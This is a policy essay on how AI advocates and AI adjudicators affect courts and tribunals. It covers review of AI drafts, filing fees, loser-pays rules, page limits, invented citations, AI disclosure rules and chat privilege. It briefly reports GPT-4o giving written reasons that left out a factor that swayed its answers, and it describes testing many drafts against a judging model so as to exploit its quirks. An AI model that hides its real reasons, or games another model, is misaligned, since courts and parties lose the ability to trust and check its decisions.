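A named arbitrator signs every AAA award, and Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* quotes the association as saying that this person "remains responsible for the decision". The signature protects the parties only if the arbitrator can tell when the draft is wrong. If ten out of 100 drafts favour the wrong party, an arbitrator who catches eight of them leaves two wrong awards, while one who trusts a polished draft and catches only two leaves eight. Sheehan's argument about writing suggests that errors will be hard to catch, because a reviewer who starts from a finished draft skips the work that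 exposes a bad first impression. The Polish examiners found the errors, but they were experts marking an exam, with no backlog of cases and good reason to be suspicious.

The AAA can at least say that both parties agreed to the procedure, whereas a defendant in a public court has no such choice. Suttle argues that accountability is what reconciles public power with the equal status of citizens, so the objection is stronger against AI judges in public courts than against AI arbitrators.

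Another objection is that an AI system's written reasons may not be its real ones. In one variation on the war crimes case, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of a judge. The defendant's character then affected its answers but never appeared in its explanations. Sympathy also seems to have influenced the human judges' decisions, though none of them wrote about it. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that contradicted their own decision, which GPT-4o never did.

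Hidden reasons are therefore a poor argument for preferring human judges. They may even be easier to detect in a model, because a court can run the same case again with one fact changed. If a tenant's politeness changes the result of a deposit dispute, a few hundred runs will show it, even if the written reasons never mention politeness. Nobody can do this with a human judge, who would remember the first version. Repeated runs can expose a bias that someone thinks to test for, but they don't explain how the model reached its decision in a particular case.

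### Trying out arguments on the judge

If a court uses a publicly available model to decide cases, an AI advocate can try 100 drafts on that model before filing one. Lawyers have always written with a particular judge in mind, but they can't test their drafts on the judge first.

Suppose drafts of the same argument have between a 40% and a 60% chance of persuading the model, spread evenly across that range. A draft chosen at random wins half the time on average. The best of 19 drafts wins 59% of the time, and the best of 99 wins 59.8%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the first 19 drafts, and if both sides test their drafts, it should largely cancel out. A party who writes a single draft without AI would be at a disadvantage. The best-performing draft may also exploit a quirk of the model instead of presenting better evidence, so the decision could become less accurate even when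 neither side has an advantage.

This matters more for some models than others, because some are much easier to persuade. A court could keep its choice of model secret or change it often. But outsiders then couldn't test the model for bias, and anyone who discovered a secret choice would have an advantage. A specialised system like the AAA's is harder to practise on than a public chatbot, although a company with many construction disputes will gradually learn how it responds.

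### One developer on every side

The tenant, the landlord and the court could all use models from the same company, and the adjudicator might favour arguments written by a related model. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o gave Claude's paper a slightly higher mark than GPT-4.1's, which is a small piece of evidence against this bias.

Shared blind spots seem a more serious problem. Suppose the parties' model and the court's model each miss a decisive legal point in 20% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in only 4% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss it in 20%, and an opposing advocate using the same model won't raise it either.

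An adjudicator from another developer would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but only some of the shared errors. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, models from three rival companies agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, but with the real court on only 46% to 54%. They suggest that similar training may be the reason, or that o1's summaries tilted some questions towards one party. The second explanation would be just as worrying for a court that relies on AI summaries, because every model that reads a slanted summary could make the same mistake. GPT-4o also gave all three Polish papers the same inflated mark for legal provisions, whichever company had built the model that wrote them.

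## Which rules could limit the volume and cost of argument?

Courts can limit the amount of argument by charging for it, through filing fees and orders that the loser pay the winner's costs, or by rationing it, through page limits and rules about who may file. A court that does neither ends up with a queue. If a judge can decide 240 cases a year and receives 300, the backlog after two years is 120 cases, and a new claimant waits six months before the judge opens the file. That wait is harder for a dismissed worker with no savings than for the employer.

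Claims are already rising at Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes about dismissal and other workplace rights. According to Dynamic Business, it received a little over 30,000 claims a year until about 2023 and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in the year to June 2026. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports the commission's preliminary finding that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal and similar cases use AI to prepare their claims. AI may not be the only cause of the strain, since the commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026) also mentions budget constraints and a rise in self-representation. The commission has shortened its settlement conferences because of the caseload (So, 2026, *Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads*), which also affects people who wrote their claims without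 AI.

### When Britain charged for employment claims

Workers in Britain could bring employment tribunal claims for free until July 2013, when the government introduced fees of £390 for simple claims, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for complex ones, such as unfair dismissal. The government mainly wanted users to pay more of the tribunals' cost, but it also hoped to deter weak claims and encourage early settlement.

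The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the judgment that ended the fees, puts the long-term fall in claims at 66% to 70%. The government estimated that a better economy would have reduced individual claims by only about 8%. From May 2014, people also had to consider free conciliation before suing, which probably kept some disputes out of the tribunals. But claims fell by 66% in the first year of fees, and most of that year came before the conciliation requirement.

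If the fees had mainly kept out weak claims, the remaining claims should have succeeded more often. The UK Government's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* shows that the share of claims that succeeded fell from 16% just before the fees to 12% in January 2014, and was about 13% in 2015. The share that failed rose from around 20% in October 2012 to over 30% two years later, although that rise had begun before the fees. The government accepted in the Supreme Court that it had no basis for saying that only stronger cases were going ahead.

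Outcomes are only a rough guide to merit. The review counted every claim that didn't succeed, settle or end in withdrawal as a failure, which probably included good claims that tribunals dismissed because the worker hadn't paid the hearing fee. Conciliation may also have settled some strong cases before they reached a tribunal. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the fees filtered out weak claims. For every 100 claims brought before the fees were introduced, about 16 succeeded. Afterwards, those 100 claims fell by 68% to 32, of which about four succeeded. That is 12 fewer successful claims. Some of the workers who would have brought them may have settled instead, but others probably got nothing.

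A flat fee deters small claims whether they are strong or weak. Suppose an employer owes a worker £500, and the worker has an 80% chance of winning. Winners could normally recover the fee from the employer, but many employers never paid. A study from just before the fees found that, even after enforcement, only 49% of successful claimants received their full award, while 16% received part of it and 35% received nothing. If we count part payment as half, the worker can expect to gain

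0.8 × 0.57 × (£500 + £390) − £390 = £16.

Another worker has a 25% chance of winning £10,000 for unfair dismissal. That worker pays the higher fee and can still expect to gain

0.25 × 0.57 × (£10,000 + £1,200) − £1,200 = £396.

The fee makes the strong claim almost worthless but leaves the weak one worth bringing. The tribunal statistics fit this explanation. Among successful race discrimination claims, the share that won less than £3,000 fell from 34% to 8% within three years. Adams and Prassl argue in *Vexatious claims* that, because of the fees, most successful claimants could expect to lose money by suing.

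The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down because they prevented access to justice in practice. Some households on low to middle incomes could pay only by giving up an acceptable standard of living. The fee could also make a small claim futile or irrational, even for people who could afford it. The government hadn't shown that the fees were the least intrusive way to achieve its aims, and the higher fee put women at a particular disadvantage because more of their claims were complex. The fees also raised less than the government had expected. After discounts for poorer claimants, they covered about 13% of the tribunals' costs instead of about a third.

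A fee that rises with the size of the claim, as in the county court, does less harm. If both workers paid 5% of what they claimed, the wage claim would be worth £214 instead of £16. But the weak dismissal claim would be worth £996, so the fee would also do less to deter weak claims.

*Have Judges Had Enough of Whinging Employees?* (2026), an article by the law firm Gannons, describes renewed discussion in Britain of fees for bringing claims, and some recent decisions that made claimants pay significant costs. AI can now do most of the work of writing a claim, so a fee would be a larger share of the cost of suing than it was in 2013, and even a small one might deter people from suing.

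### Making the loser pay

In the United States, each side normally pays its own legal costs. Under the English rule, the loser also pays the winner's. This gives both sides a reason to spend more on any case that goes ahead, because more is at stake and they may get their money back, though the rule does seem a good way to punish bad claims without discouraging good ones.

The contest model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two parties spend x and y on a dispute over V, each wins in proportion to its spending, and the loser repays a share s of the winner's costs. The claimant, who spends x, recovers s × x with probability x/(x + y) and has to repay s × y with probability y/(x + y). On average, the first amount minus the second is s × (x − y), so the claimant can expect

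V × x/(x + y) − (1 − s) × x − s × y.

The claimant can't control y, so each extra dollar it spends costs it only 1 − s dollars. If the loser repays half, both sides effectively get argument at half price, so they buy more of it. The table shows the result for $100,000.

| What the loser repays | Each side spends | Claimant's expected gain from suing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25,000 | $25,000 |
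| Half the winner's costs | $50,000 | $0 |
| Two-thirds of the winner's costs | $75,000 | −$25,000 |
| All the winner's costs, up to $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

If the loser had to repay everything, neither side would have any reason to stop spending. If the loser repays two-thirds, an evenly balanced claim isn't worth bringing, so there may be fewer cases, each far more expensive. The cap in the last row removes most of the extra spending, because a party can't recover anything it spends beyond $10,000.

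*Litigation Spending and Care under the English and American Rules* (Massenot, Maraki and Thöni, 2021) compared the two rules in an experiment. One player could pay for precautions that made an accident less likely. After an accident, both players spent money on a contest that decided the lawsuit. The English rule led to higher spending, which made the first player more careful. When the players could settle, the rule raised spending in court even further but had no effect on care or on how many cases settled. An earlier version, *Legal compliance and litigation spending under the English and American rule* (2016), also looked at strong and weak cases separately and found no significant difference in settlement rates between the rules for either.

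Other experiments found more favorable results for the English rule. Coughan and Plott, in *An Experimental Analysis of the Structure of Legal Fees*, found that it led to fewer trials, though the average dispute still cost more. *English versus American Rule* reports that it helped to screen out low-quality claims, partly because lawyers put less effort into them. These results may be compatible with those of Massenot and colleagues. Players in their experiment went to court automatically after an accident unless they settled, so it couldn't show how many people the rule would discourage from suing.

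A reform in England comes closest to a real test of the cap. In 2010 a specialist court for smaller intellectual property cases limited the costs a winner could recover to £50,000, while the High Court kept the ordinary rule. *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* (Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues, 2021) compared the two courts using more than 2,000 case files. After the cap, more patent cases arrived, larger claimants spent less, and smaller claimants settled more often but won less often. Smaller claimants probably won less often because the cap made it safer to sue with a doubtful case. But it also made it safer to bring a good case against a rich opponent, and we can't tell from the win rate how many of the new claimants were in the right.

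Cheap AI makes the English rule lopsided. A tenant who wins with a $20 chatbot has almost no costs to recover, but one who loses could owe the landlord's lawyers thousands. The rule also can't deter someone who couldn't pay the other side's costs. A court can demand money from that person in advance, but this brings back the problem with fees. In November 2026 the British Columbia Court of Appeal ordered a man appealing over his dismissal to post security for his former employer's costs. It relied partly on the weakness of his appeal and partly on evidence that he had few liquid assets, according to the summary in the BC Court of Appeal's *Recently Released Judgments* (2026).

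### Limits on pages and filings

A page limit binds both rich and poor parties, and it saves the judge time. In the earlier example, a judge who received 300 pages from each side could decide 65 cases a year. With a limit of 50 pages each, reading would take two and a half hours per case and the judge could decide 200 a year. The parties would save money too, because a limit stops them from putting their savings from AI into more argument.

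A page limit can be too short for a complex case. In eight related appeals about Indigenous land rights, the parties wanted to file 29 written arguments totalling 2,335 pages with the British Columbia Court of Appeal. The court accepted that they needed far more space than usual but allowed only 1,790 pages, which saves each judge almost 14 hours of reading at 40 pages an hour. It also told the parties to make reasonable efforts to agree on a statement of facts and to cooperate on arguments they shared. A limit is therefore workable if judges can raise it for a good reason, but requests for more pages take time to decide, and parties with AI advocates could make one in every case.

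AI should make page limits less harsh. Many self-represented litigants were once unable to cut a 300-page grievance to 30 pages, and an AI advocate can do it in minutes, though it might cut material that matters. Equal limits can also hide that one side has much more evidence, as in the earlier example of the judge who reads 50 facts from each side. Both problems would shrink if each party could file a one-page index of everything it has and show the judge any item that becomes important.

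Limits on each document aren't enough if a party can keep filing new ones. In November 2026 a Florida appeal court barred a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction from filing for himself in his case. He had allegedly "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated, according to *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026). Courts can also require a persistent litigant to get permission before filing anything. That can save a lot of work on one person, but the requests for permission also take work to handle. In another November case, in British Columbia, a litigant under such an order asked for permission to continue an application to change an earlier refusal of permission, and the court refused.

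Permission rules can't do much about the rise in filings, because most of the new litigants seem to be first-time plaintiffs with no record of abuse. A limit on the number of filings in each case would apply to them, but it would need exceptions for new evidence and for replies to the other side's motions. Otherwise, a well-resourced opponent could make them use up their limit.

### Can a judge simply stop reading?

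Judges can also limit the time they spend responding to arguments. In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal decided *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, in which a self-represented party said he had prepared his submissions with AI. Mach (2026) reports in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* that Griffin described a growing number of filings that were long, incomprehensible and full of legal language with no basis in legal principles. She also thought filings had become more aggressive. She called judges "a limited human resource" and said they would not always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless.

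The ruling didn't identify any specific AI errors in the case, and Griffin only suspected that AI was behind some of the long filings she had seen elsewhere. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor in Ottawa, has heard similar complaints from judges and tribunal members across Canada. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, pointed out that the province already had too few judges to hear every application, for reasons that go beyond AI.

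Griffin's approach changes what a party can gain from a long filing. If the judge must answer every argument, adding a fortieth takes the party no effort but takes the judge 20 minutes to answer. If the judge may pass over irrelevant arguments, adding one achieves nothing and may distract from a better one. But the party can't know in advance which arguments the judge will skip, and an unexplained rejection is hard to appeal. And if writing reasons exposes mistakes, as the Quebec judge argued, a judge who rejects the fortieth argument without writing reasons is less likely to notice that it was right.

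### Forms, screening and stages

A structured form limits argument by asking for particular facts. A worker who has to enter the date of dismissal, the reason the employer gave and the remedy they want has less room for a long argument about the history of labour law. *AI, admin, and accessibility* (McNamara, 2026) says the Fair Work Commission has moved its unfair dismissal process online, partly in response to AI-written applications. The commission has also changed the form that employers use to answer some dismissal claims. Gadens' *A system under strain* says employers must now clearly explain any objection that the commission has no power to hear the case. An objection such as a missed deadline can then end the case before anyone argues about the dismissal itself.

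Forms work badly for claims that don't fit the boxes, and an AI advocate will still fill any large box marked "other information". But they cost the parties very little and help people who don't know what matters.

Early screening lets a judge or official reject hopeless claims before the other side has to prepare a full defence. The invented numbers below show what screening depends on. Out of 100 claims, 20 are good, and a full case takes five hours while a screening takes half an hour. In both versions, the screener wrongly rejects 10% of the good claims.

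| | Claims left | Good claims lost | Court hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Screener rejects 70% of the bad claims | 42 | 2 | 260 |
| Screener rejects 40% of the bad claims | 66 | 2 | 380 |

If AI makes weak claims look better, screening may save half as much time and lose just as many good claims, as the last row shows. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns in *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* that baseless cases may now survive screening and last longer, although Shah and Levy's data don't yet show cases slowing down. The firm advises businesses that defend against such claims. A screener who asks for the missing document will be harder to fool than one who judges how professional the claim looks.

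Screening should also let parties correct procedural mistakes. In a British Columbia case about compulsory purchase, a landowner challenged the purchase in the wrong kind of application. The judge rightly dismissed the application but also rejected the landowner's arguments. The appeal court said that rejecting the arguments was an error because it took away his chance to fix the procedure and pursue the same issues at trial.

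In staged procedure, the adjudicator names the points that matter and takes them one at a time. In another British Columbia case, a driver whose car was hit from behind sued the other driver for negligence. He also sued the public insurer and nine of its employees over how they had handled his claim, and started a separate action accusing the other driver and a witness of conspiracy. The judge paused everything except the negligence claim, and the appeal court upheld the decision. During the pause, neither the driver nor an AI advocate has a reason to write long arguments about the conspiracy.

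Staging suits issues that don't overlap. In the land rights appeals, some parties wanted the court to hear their procedural challenge first. The court refused because the appeals shared too many facts and legal questions. If it had decided one issue first and then needed the same evidence for the next, the parties would have paid to present it twice. The adjudicator may also pick the wrong issues, so each party should have a page or two to say what is missing from the list before the first stage begins.

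Of these tools, staging seems to suit AI advocates best. They can answer a narrow question overnight, so several short rounds needn't take months longer than one big one. Curl and colleagues also propose better case management by judges, among other reforms.

### Rules aimed at AI itself

Some courts have put conditions on the use of AI, which can also reduce volume. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI in a Fair Work Commission case has had to disclose it and have a person verify every fact (Campbell, 2026, *Fair Work Commission AI disclosure rules now in force for employers*). A committee that advises Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is considering a verification rule too (Couloumbis, 2026, *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*). Checking 300 pages takes about ten times as long as checking 30, so a verification rule makes long filings more time-consuming. This is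 harder on a tenant who has to do the checking in the evening than on a company that can pay its staff to do it. The rule also won't limit length if people say they have checked the facts when they haven't.

ArentFox Schiff notes that a growing number of US federal courts have warned self-represented litigants that using AI could lead to fines or dismissal. These warnings could limit volume, but they may deter careful people with good claims more than careless people with bad ones. National rules don't look close. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes a rulemaking effort that officials may soon shelve because of disagreement over the burden on lawyers and how to define AI.

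### What if more claims are a good thing?

Many people with good claims used to stay silent because they couldn't write a complaint or afford someone who could, so the old number of claims was never the right number. All these tools are based on the assumption that there is too much argument, but if AI brings those people to court, a fuller docket is a sign of progress. *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*, from Dynamic Business, describes one Australian worker who won with AI's help and another who used it and ended up $1,230 poorer. A rule that discouraged both workers would have prevented the win as well as the loss.

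The Supreme Court's reasoning in the fees case strengthens this objection. People have a right to present an arguable claim even if it fails, and they often can't tell beforehand whether it will. Tribunals also benefit people who never use them. An employer who knows that workers can sue over £500 has a reason to pay everyone on time.

But extra claims can also take court time from people whose claims are already waiting. Suppose AI brings 100 extra claims, ten of them good, and each takes a judge five hours. The court spends 500 hours to help ten wronged people, or 50 hours each. Without new judges, that time comes from other claimants, some of whom were wronged too. If forms, screening and staging let the court decide each bad claim in one hour, while good claims still take five, the total falls to 140 hours, or 14 for each good claim. This suggests that courts should try to make weak claims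 quick to decide before considering keeping them out.

Differences in wealth are also a reason to ration argument rather than charge for it. The Supreme Court gave the example of a single mother working as a university secretary. By the government's own method of calculation, the £390 fee would have taken everything she had left after the barest necessities for two months. A large employer wouldn't notice it. A 50-page limit would do the secretary little harm, because she probably has only a few documents, and it would stop the employer from overwhelming her with documents. The limit does most harm to someone who has a complicated claim and doesn't know how to shorten it, but a judge can make an exception for that person more easily than for everyone who can't quite afford a fee.

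Courts could check whether the extra claims and pages are useful by asking experienced lawyers to read a random sample of claims from before and after AI, without knowing the date or the result, and estimate how many had merit. The total number of claims with merit matters more than their share. Courts would also need to record the hours judges spend on each case, how long other people wait, and what claimants receive, including in settlements.

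A court could test a limit of 30 pages a side on finished cases. Two judges would each decide from the full file, to show how often judges disagree anyway, and a third would decide from the 30 pages a side. If the two judges with full files agree in 85% of cases, and the third agrees with them in 84%, the extra pages made almost no difference to the decisions. If the third agrees with them in only 70%, the limit is too tight.

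## Which rules could keep AI advocates honest and evenly matched?

A page limit doesn't stop a party from filing false statements. Courts have long relied on lawyers to prevent this, because a lawyer's duties to the court come before those to the client. A lawyer must not mislead the court, must disclose binding law that goes against the client if the other side has missed it, and must check a document before signing it.

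The duty to disclose covers law but generally not facts. If the landlord's lawyer finds a binding ruling that helps the tenant, the lawyer has to tell the judge. The lawyer may keep quiet about the cleaner's email on the old stain, unless the rules on exchanging documents require otherwise, but must not tell the judge that the stain was new.

These duties only partly carry over to a party who uses an AI advocate and has no lawyer.

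| Duty | Lawyer who uses AI | Self-represented litigant who uses AI | Company that provides the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to mislead the court | Yes | Yes | No |
| To disclose adverse law | Yes | Generally no | No |
| To check before signing | Yes | Yes, though judges may expect less | No |

In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. In England, a party who signs a claim without honestly believing it can be in contempt of court. So when a tenant relies on a chatbot instead of a lawyer, the tenant has to check the filing, despite being the person least able to do so, and nobody on the tenant's side has to disclose adverse law. The company that provides the chatbot has no duty to the court, though it may have duties to its customers.

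A lawyer who signs a filing takes on the whole burden of checking it, including any research the client did. In June 2025, the English High Court decided *Ayinde* together with a second case, in which a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done partly with AI. Of the 45 authorities in that case, 18 did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. It referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

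### How common are invented citations?

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since built a database of court decisions about invented material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve self-represented litigants, but more than 800 involve lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Lawyers therefore account for roughly a third of the cases, despite their training and the risk of losing their licences.

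The number of new cases has fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, but that figure will rise because decisions reach Charlotin's database late. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, counted 2,184 cases in mid-October, so Charlotin added 150 in about six weeks. That is more than the fourth quarter's total, so some of them must date from earlier quarters. But AI use has been growing, so even a flat count would mean fewer invented citations per AI-assisted filing. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem.

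The database covers only what courts noticed and wrote about. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). British counts have the same uncertainty. A barrister's tracker, which reached 100 cases in October, includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

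A Nebraska case from 4 December shows why the source of fictitious citations can be hard to establish. A lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that didn't exist. She admitted that she hadn't checked enough, but said that no generative AI had written that section. The Nebraska Supreme Court didn't decide where the citations came from, because lawyers have to verify their sources either way, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). It referred her for possible discipline and struck the citations and accompanying arguments, so her client lost those arguments.

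### Who pays for the mistake?

Penalties for lawyers vary widely. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI, but still granted part of his motion (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they are right on the merits. So although an invented citation is good evidence that a lawyer was careless, it is only weak evidence that the client should lose.

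Self-represented litigants have no law licence for a court to suspend, so courts restrict their access instead. After one litigant submitted AI-generated filings with false citations and misleading arguments, a Florida appeal court in May 2026 barred them from filing anything more there unless a Florida lawyer signs it (Perez 2026, *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI*). For someone who can't afford a lawyer, this may be much harsher than a $1,000 fine.

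Better models will probably make the remaining errors harder to spot. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on rulings that a court had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. The cases they cited were real, so checking for fake ones would not catch these errors.

Such a search would also miss an argument that cites real law but makes no sense. In September 2026 Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal criticised a family lawyer's "frivolous, scattershot arguments" and called her filings "AI slop". The judges warned that lawyers and self-represented litigants can use AI to produce "extensive and confounding documents" that delay cases and overwhelm busy courts. They said they might refer her to the state bar. She denies using AI for any court filing (Wilkins 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop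 Is Getting So Bad*). If her denial is true, a ban on AI would not have prevented these filings, but the existing ban on frivolous arguments applies whether or not AI wrote them.

### Rules about falsehood and rules about AI

The table compares the main rules that courts have adopted or are considering. The Civil Justice Council (CJC) advises on the civil courts of England and Wales.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Target |
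|---|---|---|
| Duty to check AI research (*Ayinde*, England) | In force for lawyers | Falsehood |
| Certificate that cited authorities exist and are accurately cited | Adopted in one US state; Pennsylvania is considering a verification rule | Falsehood |
| Disclosure of AI use (Fair Work Commission, Australia) | In force since October, with a duty to verify facts | AI use, plus falsehood |
| Declarations about AI in witness statements and expert reports (CJC) | Recommended in October, not yet a rule | AI's influence on evidence |
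| Reliability test for machine-generated evidence (proposed US Rule 707) | Stalled, at least three years away in May | Unreliable evidence |

A certificate adds little to a lawyer's existing duties, but it could remind a self-represented litigant to look up each case. The US state's new rule, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, covers whether citations are accurate as well as whether the cited cases exist. This matters because a model can cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support.

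Judges learn less from disclosure of AI use as AI becomes normal. Suppose 70 of 100 filings used AI, and invented cases appear in five of those and in one of the other 30. A judge who checks only the filings that disclosed AI will examine 70 and still miss one of the six with invented cases. A program that looks up every citation in all 100 filings could find all six. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, already offers one that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. A court could run it at filing and return a defective document before the opponent pays anyone to read it. A person would still have to check whether each real case supports the argument.

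The CJC largely took this view of advocacy. Its final report recommends no general duty for lawyers to declare AI use in written arguments, and rejects a general duty to name their tools (Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*). Lawyers would remain responsible for what they file. Evidence is different because a judge needs to know what the witness remembers. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, and experts would have to explain any such use in enough detail for the other side to test it. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to turn these recommendations into a practice direction, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

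In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked it for the most tear-jerking victim statement possible, to obtain the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way (Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts*, 2026, summarising a Guardian report).

The Civil Justice Council's working group had no mandate to consider self-represented litigants, so it asked for urgent work on guidance for them. Extending the witness declaration to them unchanged would cause problems. A self-represented tenant is usually both the party and the main witness, and the same chatbot may write the argument and the account of what happened. The chatbot can easily turn "I think the carpet was old" into "the carpet was at least eight years old". But a tenant who writes poorly may need help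 to give any account at all. The AI advocate could ask neutral questions and record the answers word for word. The council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), already treated transcription and spell-checking as uses that need no declaration.

Under American evidence law, an expert's opinion must rest on enough facts and on reliable methods, but a party might avoid that test by submitting a machine's output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would address this gap by applying the same test to the output (LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). If a tenant's AI advocate concluded from a photograph that a stain was five years old, the tenant would have to show that the method was reliable before using the conclusion as evidence. Few tenants could do that, but a large landlord could pay for the validation.

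In May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to advance the rule, which put it more than three years from taking effect (Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026). The committee planned a small conference on the rule for the autumn. The American Bar Association opposes the rule because it considers the existing rules on experts sufficient, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

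### Can the other side read the chat?

A tenant might tell a chatbot, "I did spill some wine, but that was years ago." The landlord would want to see that message. If the tenant had said it to a lawyer, attorney-client privilege would normally keep it secret. American law also protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, under the work product doctrine. In 2026, American judges began to decide whether either protection covers conversations with a chatbot.

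A former executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. In February, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work product protection covered the documents (*United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff 2026). He held that privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer, and because its provider's privacy policy allowed the company to use the conversations for training and disclose them to others. Work product protection did not apply because the lawyers had not asked the executive to do the research. Rakoff added that if they had, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent.

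On the same day as Rakoff's initial ruling, a federal judge in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's use of ChatGPT. The judge reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so typing something into one does not reveal it to an opponent. In March, Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell went further in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell 2026). A self-represented litigant is both the party and the advocate, so has no lawyer to give the instructions Rakoff required. She thought it would be unfair to hold such litigants to the same standards as represented ones while denying them the same protection (EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision*, 2026).

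A Texas business court also disagreed with Rakoff. It privately reviewed a company representative's ChatGPT conversations and protected most of them, though the company had to list the case documents he had shared with ChatGPT. Another court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's account. *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes these rulings and notes that they come from trial-level judges and bind no other court. No appeal court had considered the question when the firm wrote.

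Experts get much less protection because the other side must be able to test their methods. In a ruling reported in December, a federal judge held that an expert's opinion was based partly on the prompts her team had used to choose which documents she read. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts (Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*, 2026).

So far, a self-represented litigant in an American civil case has a fairly good chance of keeping a chat private. The person most at risk may be someone who has a lawyer but asks a chatbot for a second opinion on their own. A company can avoid this risk by having its lawyers direct and supervise its legal chatbots, as Bloomberg Law advises in *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026). Companies are also advised to routinely ask self-represented opponents to disclose their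 AI tools and prompts. Even if the request fails, the opponent has to spend an evening on legal research to respond to it.

The court in *Morgan* protected the litigant's AI chats but restricted which tools he could use with confidential material. He had to name any AI system to which he had already uploaded such material. From then on, he could upload it only to a provider whose contract barred the provider from training on it or disclosing it, and allowed him to have it deleted. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that this excludes most free and cheap tools. The rule is reasonable, but it gives the richer party the better AI advocate for the most important documents.

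### What equal access leaves unequal

Equality of arms doesn't require identical resources. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of two British activists who had defended themselves without legal aid when McDonald's sued them for libel. The trial took 313 days in court and involved about 130 witnesses and 40,000 pages of documents. The court found the trial unfair, but said the state need not make the parties completely equal as long as each has a reasonable chance to present its case. An AI advocate could have searched the documents for the activists, but they would still have had to cross-examine the witnesses themselves.

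The contest model can show how much inequality might survive equal access. Suppose a letting agency has a model that is four times as productive as the tenant's, twice as much useful data, and one and a half times the skill in using them. If these advantages multiply, its effective effort is 12 times the tenant's, and the tenant wins one time in 13, or about 8%. The same model for both sides reduces the ratio to three and raises the tenant's chance to 25%. Shared data would raise it to 40%. (The numbers are invented, and the merits matter in a real dispute.)

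| Measure | Money | Data | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded AI advocate | Pays for the model, but not for experts or time off work | Little effect, unless the funder also buys data | Helps if it asks the user the right questions |
| Minimum standard for AI advocates | Might raise prices | No effect | Helps if the test includes untrained users |
| Disclosure of tools used | Reveals a gap without closing it | No effect | No effect |
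| Same model for both sides | Equalises the model, but not how much each side runs it | No effect | Little effect |
| Easier rules on unlicensed practice | Lowers the price of help | No effect | Helps most if a person can also speak at the hearing |

None of them does much about data such as a repeat player's settlement files. A court or regulator could require frequent litigants to report what they paid in each type of dispute, then publish the figures without names. This would cost little and would improve every tenant's AI advocate, including the free ones.

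A publicly funded AI advocate seems most useful for people who now rely on the weakest free models. It has a conflict of interest when the opponent is the government, as in a benefits appeal. An independent legal aid body could choose the system, or give people credit to spend on one of several. Funding won't equalise a tenant and a landlord if the landlord can pay to run the same model 1,000 times, though this matters less in a small dispute.

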